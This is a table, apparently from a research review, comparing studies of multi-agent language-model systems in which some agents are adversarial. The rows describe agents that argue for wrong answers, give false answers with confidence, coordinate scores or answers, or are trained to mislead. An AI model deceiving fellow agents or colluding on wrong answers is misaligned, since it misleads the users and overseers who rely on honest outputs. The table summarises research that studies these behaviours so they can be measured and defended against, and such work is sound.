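| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and 3.1 8B (old) | Yes, for maths | None: weaker models doing their best | 6 of 7 by the authors' count | Accuracy |
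| Lee and colleagues | From GPT-3.5-turbo (old) to GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Mostly | Wrong answers with false confidence | 1 to 3 of 7 | Accuracy |
| Jo and Park | Mixed models, mostly from 2025 | Partly | Crude answers, coordinated scores | Up to 7 of 15 evaluators | Accuracy |
| Wolf and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Mixtral and WizardLM (old) | Not the final agent in the reading task | Argues for a wrong answer | 1 of 7 in the main tests | Accuracy |
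| Huang, Zou and colleagues | Six models from 2025 and 2026 | Only from memory | Repeats one false answer | 1 or 3 of 10 | Accuracy of private answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4o (old) | Partly, by looking up documents | Coordinated on one wrong answer | 3 of 5 | Accuracy |
| Ju and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B (small, 2026) | Partly | Strong: trained to mislead | 1 of 4 | Agreement and accuracy |
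| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 13 models, several from late 2026 | Yes, by asking again | None: a careless colleague | 1 colleague | Accuracy |
| Heo and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | Yes, by watching each other | Misbehaves about 30% of the time | 1 of 4 | Identification and output |
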